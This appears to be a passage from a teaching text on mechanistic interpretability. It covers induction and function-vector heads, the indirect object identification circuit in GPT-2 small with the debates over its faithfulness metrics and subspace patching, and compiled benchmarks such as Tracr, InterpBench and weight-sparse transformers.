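*In-context learning* is a model's ability to use its prompt to make better predictions without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. This difference is about 0.4 in their models, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

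They studied 34 transformers and gave six arguments:

- **Timing.** Induction heads form during a short period early in training, and the loss difference rises from below 0.15 to about 0.4 in the same period. One-layer models show neither change.
- **Architecture.** Mixing each token's key with the previous token's key makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models with this change do improve in context, and two-layer models improve earlier than usual.
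- **Ablation.** Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminates almost all of the loss difference.
- **Flexibility.** Some heads in a 13-billion-weight model that copy random tokens also do more abstract things. One attends to the matching word in another language. Another helps to label invented phrases such as "June grape" by their pattern (month and fruit), and puts about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right pattern.
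- **Mechanism.** The known circuit should help with any repeated text, and the same circuit could match similar tokens instead of identical ones.
- **Continuity.** Large models resemble small ones on all these measurements, so the mechanism may well be the same.

Ablation is the strongest of these arguments, but Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, which range from 13 million to 13 billion weights. They rated their own evidence accordingly:

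| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Even "medium" may overstate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The evidence on timing comes from only about 15 checkpoints per large model. As Olsson and colleagues point out, other kinds of composition between heads could form in the same period, and large models have more heads available for them.

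Their measure is also odd in that all the models with two to 40 layers score about 0.4. The large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts. The score doesn't show whether large models are better than small ones at learning tasks from a prompt.

### Function vector heads

Researchers more often use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples. For example, given "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", it should continue with "dry". An induction head would have little to copy here, because "dry" doesn't occur in the prompt.

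A *function vector head* (FV head) writes a vector that represents the task, such as "give the opposite". The sum of these heads' outputs is a *function vector*, which can make a model perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. To find FV heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

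Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They replaced the outputs of 1 to 20% of the heads with averages and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) had reported in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* that removing induction heads hurts few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt at first found the same, although removing FV heads hurt accuracy more.

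However, the two kinds of head are hard to separate. Few heads are in the top 2% for both scores, but FV heads typically have higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, and many of them behave like induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations but spared induction heads in the top 2% for FV score and FV heads in the top 2% for induction score. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still did a lot of damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

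This is strong evidence against induction heads as the main cause of few-shot learning in the larger models. However, the control excludes heads that score highly on both measures from both groups, so the experiment cannot measure how much their induction behaviour contributes.

By contrast, in models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced the loss difference, the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, more than removing FV heads did, although the gap narrowed with model size. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers therefore comes from using one name for two different abilities.

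*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) found the same division. It compared a standard model with a "grown" one, which gains layers during training, and a "looped" one, which runs the same layers repeatedly. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads. The study also measured the damage at each position in a text. After the first few tokens, removing FV heads initially did more damage, but this soon levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. That is plausible, since a longer text offers more sequences to repeat. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the standard one did, so model size is not the only factor that affects the balance between the two kinds of head.

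The task also matters. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used artificial token sequences that a model could learn only from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights performed at chance, and a 3-billion-weight model did only somewhat better. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested SpiritLM, which handles both speech and text. Of the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores for speech, 25 were not in the top 50 for text. Removing only those 25 hurt a speech task about as much as removing all 50.

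### Copying tokens and copying concepts

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish *token induction heads*, which copy one token at a time, from *concept induction heads*, which copy whole words or names. They studied four models with about seven or eight billion weights each.

One test for telling concept heads from token heads uses words of several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). The prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens and "w". Researchers take a head's output from just before the final "w" and patch it into a prompt whose first half is different. A token head should make "w" more likely as the next token. If the patch also makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head has probably copied something about the whole word. Concept heads tend to attend to "wing", the end of the word, where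 models often store its meaning.

Ablations in Llama-2-7b separated the two kinds clearly:

| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | still works | much worse |

Without its 32 strongest token heads, the model often paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. After the same operation, Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. The results were less clear for Pythia-6.9b, and the separation was weaker for single-token words.

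Concept heads and FV heads also have different effects in translation. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian. When they patched these outputs into a prompt for translating another word from Japanese to Chinese, the model gave the Chinese word for "child". Patching FV heads between translation prompts instead changed the output language but kept the word's meaning. However, in both Llama models, the strongest concept head was also the strongest FV head.

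The classroom test is good for finding token heads because its random tokens prevent a head from relying on meaning. But the strongest token heads and the strongest concept heads in these models hardly overlap, so a student who ranks Llama-2-7b's heads by induction score will miss most of the heads the model needs for translation.

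## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

Induction heads are also part of the best-known circuit in a language model, where they play a different role. GPT-2 small uses this circuit for *indirect object identification* (IOI), the task of continuing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the circuit to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Other researchers have re-examined it often, so students who work through ARENA's exercise on it can also see how well a published circuit holds up under further study.

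### The task and its measure

John is the subject of the sentence and Mary the indirect object, so Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". They generated sentences from 15 templates, using 100 first names and both orders of the names. Over 100,000 sentences, the average logit difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

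GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49% because it also assigned probability to words that aren't names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the model, probably because it counts an answer as correct only when the right name beats every other token. The logit difference compares only the two names.

### How the circuit works

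A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the repeated one and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues propose that the circuit does the same, using seven classes of heads. The head numbers below give the layer first and then the head within that layer, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | label "and" as the token after "John" |
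| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | attend to names and lower their logits |
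| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | mostly copy names if the name movers are missing |

The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads attend to "and", the token after the first "John", as they would in any repeated sequence. Usually this would raise the logit of "and", but here later heads use the output as a sign that "John" has occurred before and as a pointer to its position. Wang and colleagues did not determine how the pointer works.

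The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) move this information from the second "John" to the end of the sentence. They pass on two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was roughly

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and the name variable is 0 if the signal refers to an unrelated name. Reversing the position alone should therefore give −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model now gave "John" the higher probability. The position signal seems to depend on the distance between the two "John"s, since lengthening the sentence's opening had almost no effect.

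The name movers use these signals in their queries. On average, they put 59% of their attention on the indirect object. They also copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through these heads' value and output matrices, the name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The backup heads are the eight strongest of these that belonged to no other class. Four act much like name movers, while the others are less uniform, and one of them is biased towards the wrong name.

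### The exercise and path patching

Students can find the circuit by working backwards from the answer. They start with direct logit attribution, which picks out a few heads in the last layers, including 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which contribute positively to the correct answer, and 10.7 and 11.10, which contribute negatively. The duplicate-token heads barely show up because they affect the answer through other heads.

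Students can find these earlier steps with activation patching. A suitable corrupted prompt ends "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. In the early layers, students have to patch the residual stream at the second mention of the subject to change the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads move the information to the final "to", so patching at that position starts to work instead. Patching individual heads shows that head 8.6, for example, matters. It doesn't show whether 8.6 acts through the name movers, because changing its output affects everything after it.

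*Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced, tests one connection at a time. To test whether 8.6 (the sender) influences the query of 9.9 (the receiver), a student takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the original and corrupted prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head fixed at its original output, except 8.6, which gets its output from the corrupted prompt.
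3. Record the query that 9.9 would compute in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only that query replaced, let all later components react, and measure the change in logit difference.

Fixing the other heads in step 2 prevents the change from reaching head 9.9 through them. The MLPs still recompute their outputs, however, so a "direct" connection between two heads can pass through MLP layers. Testing all 108 possible senders in layers 0 to 8 takes two stored runs and two more per sender, or 218 runs for each pair of prompts, which is manageable only with a small model.

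Wang and colleagues used corrupted prompts with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. They first found the name movers by taking the logits as the receiver, then found the S-inhibition heads by taking the name movers' queries as the receiver. They found the duplicate-token and induction heads using the S-inhibition heads' values, and finally the previous-token heads using the induction heads' keys.

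### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To check the result, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name it is or whether it repeats.

Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) that of the circuit. The three criteria are:

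- **Faithfulness.** The circuit should perform like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference.
- **Completeness.** The circuit and the model should still perform alike after losing the same heads. For every set K of circuit heads, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where ∖ means "without". It was small for random sets and for whole classes, but a search for bad cases found sets with gaps of up to 3.09.
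- **Minimality.** Every head should make a difference in some situation. For each head v there should be a set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every head in the circuit passed 1% of 3.56.

Completeness is necessary because models can contain spare mechanisms. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one to answer correctly. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful. But if every head in the circuit the researcher found is removed, that circuit stops working while the full model still answers correctly using the other one.

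The gap of 3.09 is almost as large as the model's whole logit difference, so GPT-2 small has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The sets that produced such gaps mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

The minimality threshold is also low. Restoring head 8.10 when the other S-inhibition heads are missing raises the logit difference from 0.24 to 1.01, but restoring backup head 9.0 in its own test raises it only from 0.41 to 0.45.

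A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness alone is a poor guide. It has only 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, yet its gap from the full model is 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. A student who ranked the two by faithfulness would choose the simpler one, although removing heads at random easily shows that it is incomplete.

All these tests left the MLPs in place. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 87% figure therefore applies to the 26 heads and all 12 complete MLP layers together.

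### How the test affects the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the faithfulness test with small changes in method. Replacing activations with those from a single corrupted prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Scores were higher when they ablated the connections between heads instead of the heads' whole outputs. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which tests specific connections at specific tokens, had a median score well above 100%.

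In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same 26 heads on a scale from 0% for an empty circuit to 100% for the full model. The circuit scored 96% with averages, 64% with activations from a single corrupted prompt, and 91% with constants trained to keep the output close to the model's.

The faithfulness score even depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 88% and 500%, which average to 294%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. The circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. When Miller and colleagues scored prompts individually, the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores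 reached tens of thousands of percent.

Scores were also consistently higher when the subject came first in the sentence, as in the John and Mary example. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes a similar result for circuits that an automated method found in GPT-2. A circuit found on sentences with the indirect object first scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the subject first. A circuit found on sentences with the subject first scored −0.25 and 0.12 on the same two types, in the same order. Both circuits are poor, but their scores depended more on the type of sentence used for testing than on the type used for discovery.

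Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation method partly defines the task. Replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the heads that supply it. Replacing them with averages keeps that information. Neither choice is wrong, but a faithfulness score means little unless the ablation method is reported with it.

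### Errors and altered prompts

A good explanation of a model should also account for the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues looked at the rare sentences for which GPT-2 small prefers the repeated name. With averages as replacements, the circuit matched the model's answer on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong, because the circuit answered the rest correctly.

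Adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit raised the share of the model's errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on a separate test set. Agreement on the model's correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The set had only 225 errors among 26,000 sentences, so the larger circuit reproduced about 137 more errors but disagreed with about 106 more correct answers, and its overall agreement with the model improved only slightly.

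The proposed algorithm should fail when both names repeat, because crossing out repeated names then leaves none. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands anything over. GPT-2 small chose "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. Inserting a sentence that mentioned John a third time did not reduce accuracy in this way. The prediction was useful but only partly right, since the model still chose "Mary" in most cases.

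Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on similar sentences:

| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit does better than the model on sentences that its supposed algorithm cannot solve. The test causes this because the circuit includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", so running it alone removes the signal that "Mary" has also repeated. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

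Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered sentences and found the same 26 heads each time. The circuits needed only ten more connections for each extra "Mary", and with these they recovered 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. This is good evidence that the heads are general, but the three-step algorithm is less general because it doesn't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. One clue is that head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is Mary.

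### Why some heads oppose the right answer

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions, which would lower its loss when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general role. It lowers the logit of a word from earlier in the text that the model is about to repeat. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely. It lowers the logit of "Mary" in the IOI task for the same reason.

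To measure how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Copy suppression explains the head's behavior across a whole distribution of text, beyond the 15 sentence templates covered by the label "negative name mover", but it doesn't predict exactly how strongly the head will act in a given text.

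Copy suppression also explains 39% of the compensation that Wang and colleagues had seen. Without the name movers, there is no strong prediction of "Mary" to suppress, so the negative heads stop lowering its logit. The backup heads instead attend more to names when the name movers haven't copied them.

Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, which explains part of the compensation, in Pythia models trained without dropout, though it was weaker. Dropout therefore can't be necessary for copy suppression.

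### The dispute over subspace patching

The position signal has only two values, because the subject comes either first or second, so a single direction in the activations could hold it. Researchers can test a direction by patching only the part of an activation that lies along it:

patched = b + (a·v − b·v)v

Here b is the original activation, a is the activation from the other prompt, and v is a unit vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains v to change the model's answer as intended.

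Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can succeed even when the model doesn't use that direction. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals x. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. Yet patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction midway between the first two axes gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in the first value to make the second nonzero.

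Something similar can happen in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, where at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues tested MLP layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but has no important role in the circuit:

| Patched at the final token | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
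| Trained direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in that stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The trained MLP direction seems important, although patching the entire layer slightly improves the model's performance. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output also eliminates most of the direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". They accept the direction in the residual stream as a real representation of name position, and they checked it with further experiments.

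Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the third hidden value in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, fails the same test. Removing the part of its direction that has no effect on the output changes the patched result from 5 to 1.8. They also argue that changing 4.2% of answers means the search failed, and that a fall in logit difference can look large when the model's choice was close to begin with. Makelov and colleagues had defended that measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

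The reply shows that the test for an illusion can reject a correct direction, so the test is not sufficient on its own. But Wu and colleagues got the same main experimental result, changing about 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP. The practical lesson for students is to patch the whole component as well as the direction, and to test a trained direction on prompts that were not used to train it.

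Wu and colleagues also found that the signal extends beyond the listed S-inhibition heads. No direction within a single layer 8 head changed any answers, and heads 8.6 and 8.10 together changed fewer than 20%. These two heads mattered most, but the full effect needed contributions from the rest of the layer.

### Another task and larger models

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick looked for the same circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, and found all its main parts. The negative movers in GPT-2 small work against the right answer, but the one in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, helps with the task because it attends only to the second "John" and lowers its logit. It is the most important head for the logit difference.

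Merullo and colleagues then studied a task with no names, in which the prompt lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the pencil's colour. Of the 32 most important heads for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. The duplicate-token, induction and mover heads were largely the same. The main difference was that three "content gatherer" heads directed the movers' attention towards the right token, whereas the IOI task relies on inhibition heads to direct it away from the wrong one.

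The overlap depends on which heads count as important, but an intervention provides stronger evidence. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours in the list but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but didn't help, because they spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the IOI task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. These heads seem to form a general mechanism for choosing between items in a text, which the model also uses to identify indirect objects.

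Researchers studying larger models have more recently often looked for explanations other than a short list of heads. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) analyses the task in three sizes of GPT-2 and in LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. It describes the mechanism as a "core", a small subspace of the activations with 7 to 21 dimensions, depending on the model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the three criteria of Wang and colleagues to a different behaviour. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer, while one of 189 heads did better than the intact model. The paper acknowledges that it does not describe a sparse circuit.

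### The task as a benchmark

Developers of automatic methods for finding circuits often test them on GPT-2 small because they can compare the results with the published circuit. *IBCircuit* (2026) still begins its evaluation by testing whether a new method recovers circuits from earlier work, including this one. Such a comparison measures agreement with Wang and colleagues, so if a better method found heads they missed, those heads would count as mistakes.

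*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller et al., 2025) includes the IOI task but scores circuits by their effect on the model. In one of its two tracks, entrants submit circuits of several sizes, and the score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. This avoids choosing a single cut-off, although the score still depends on the ablation. In the other track, entrants say where and how a model represents a variable, and the organisers test the claim by intervening on that representation. Attribution methods and methods that train a mask over the model's connections did best in the first track. In the second, sparse autoencoder features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations.

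A competition that used the benchmark improved on some of these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several circuit-finding methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well. In the track on variables, nonlinear methods improved results substantially.

The circuit is also less useful as a test now that it is well known. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the main classes of heads from memory and correctly listed heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers, though it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. So a student or an AI agent can give the expected answer without running an experiment. Sentences with two repeated names make a better assignment, because the memorized algorithm gives no answer for them.

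## Transformers whose mechanism is known in advance

Teachers have no known correct answer against which to check explanations of the indirect object circuit. Marking an explanation of a network right or wrong requires ground truth, a term people use for three kinds of knowledge. A teacher can know the *task*, meaning the right output for every input; the *features* in the data, as with the toy network that compresses five invented features into two dimensions; or the *mechanism*, meaning the steps by which the weights turn an input into an output. The teacher must know the mechanism to determine whether an explanation of the network is correct.

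A transformer can learn a task without using the rule that generated its labels, as a challenge from Stephen Casper of MIT illustrates. He trained a one-layer transformer to sort pairs of numbers into two classes by a secret rule, and asked for the rule. On a grid of all 113 × 113 pairs, the two classes form shapes. According to *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, the model had memorized the shapes and used no equation. It also barely used attention, since it still labelled 92.7% of the pairs correctly with its attention pattern fixed at the average. Casper acknowledges in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the winners explained how the model worked instead of finding his rule.

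### From a program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every operation acts on a whole sequence at once. Elementwise operations, such as comparing each token with "x", correspond to MLP layers. `select` compares all pairs of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, which gives an attention pattern. `aggregate` then averages a sequence over the marked positions, as an attention head averages value vectors. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

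This program computes what fraction of the tokens so far, including the current one, are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights. It determines which operations depend on which and what values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into an MLP or attention block, arranges the blocks in layers, gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices.

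For this program, the stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP layer writes `is_x`, the second attention layer writes `frac_prevs`, and the last MLP layer does nothing. On the input "x a c x", the second attention layer works like this:

| | start token | x | a | c | x | Output |
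|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Attention from first x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention from a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Attention from c | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Attention from last x | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr makes the scores extreme. A selected position scores 100, an unselected one 0, and the start token 50. The start token therefore receives attention only when the program selects nothing else.

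### Testing a method against the program

Because the program is known, students can predict the result of an experiment before running it. Suppose they take activations from a run on "a a c x", for which the output is 0, 0, 0, 1/4, and patch them into the run on "x a c x":

| Patched at the first token | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Whole stream, before the first MLP layer | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 |
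| Token coordinates only, after that MLP layer | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| `is_x` only, after that MLP layer | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 |
| Whole stream, after the second attention layer | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Any other result means the student's code has a bug. In the third row, a probe could still read the token from the patched coordinates, but no later layer uses them to tell "x" from "a".

Patching can also mislead in this example. Both prompts have the same positions, so patching the position coordinates changes nothing, even though the attention head depends on them to choose where to attend. Setting the head's queries and keys to zero reveals this dependence, because the head then averages over all five positions, including the start token, and every output becomes 2/5. A student who relied only on patching between these prompts would leave a necessary connection out of the circuit, but could find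 the mistake by checking the circuit against the program.

Students can grade an automatic circuit-finding method the same way. The method ranks the model's connections by importance, and the program shows which ones belong to the circuit. A common score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

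### Why compiled weights are unlike trained ones

Compiled models are unrealistically easy to read. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and every variable has its own coordinates, so there is no superposition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they also often have more layers than they need and far wider embeddings than trained models. RASP programs compute definite values, whereas heads in language models often just make some tokens more or less likely. For example, the negative name movers in GPT-2 small have no natural counterpart in RASP.

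A method could therefore succeed on compiled models just by inspecting one coordinate at a time. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a "minimum bar". They add that a method might fail on these models because it relies on something only trained models have.

Training a matrix to compress the residual stream made the models more realistic. The fraction program still worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, so the program no longer described it exactly. It seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity instead of using a separate coordinate for each possible position.

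### InterpBench

Another approach is to train an ordinary network to follow a program chosen in advance. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to match a program's attention patterns as well as its answers, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. But matching attention patterns does not control what the rest of the network computes.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) use interchange interventions during training to control how a transformer computes its output. They assign each head and MLP layer of a compiled model to a component of a new transformer, which has extra heads. In both models, they copy the value of a matching component from a run on one input into a run on another, and they penalize the new model if its output differs from the compiled model's. An earlier version of this training intervened only on the assigned components, and they found that the unassigned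 ones often contributed to the output. Their stricter version also patches the unassigned components and penalizes any effect on the output.

The collection contains 86 models, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights are distributed much as they are after ordinary training. The answer key is less detailed than Tracr's, because it specifies which head or MLP layer computes each variable but not how the weights inside that component do it. There is also some doubt about the key, because some components outside the circuit mattered when they were set to zero, though not when they were replaced with averages.

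One comparison tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, beat subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the model's components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based partly on circuits that people had found by hand, was inconclusive about which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, did poorly, but a refined version that uses integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC.

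Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such small models will not give faithful results on the largest ones. But they also found that gradients in the InterpBench models were very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every intervention test. Gradient-based methods may therefore have done badly because of how these models were trained, and could do better on naturally trained ones.

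### Training a model to be legible

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) also changed the training in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, but without choosing a mechanism. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

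Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still worked when everything else was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects either kind of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task.

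A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text, much as the compiled program averages `is_x`, and another head applies a threshold. If this account is right, a long enough list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A surprising prediction that comes true is about the best evidence available when there is no known mechanism to check the account against.

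Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody will train a leading model this way. Gao and colleagues also trained "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that many of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

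### When several explanations fit

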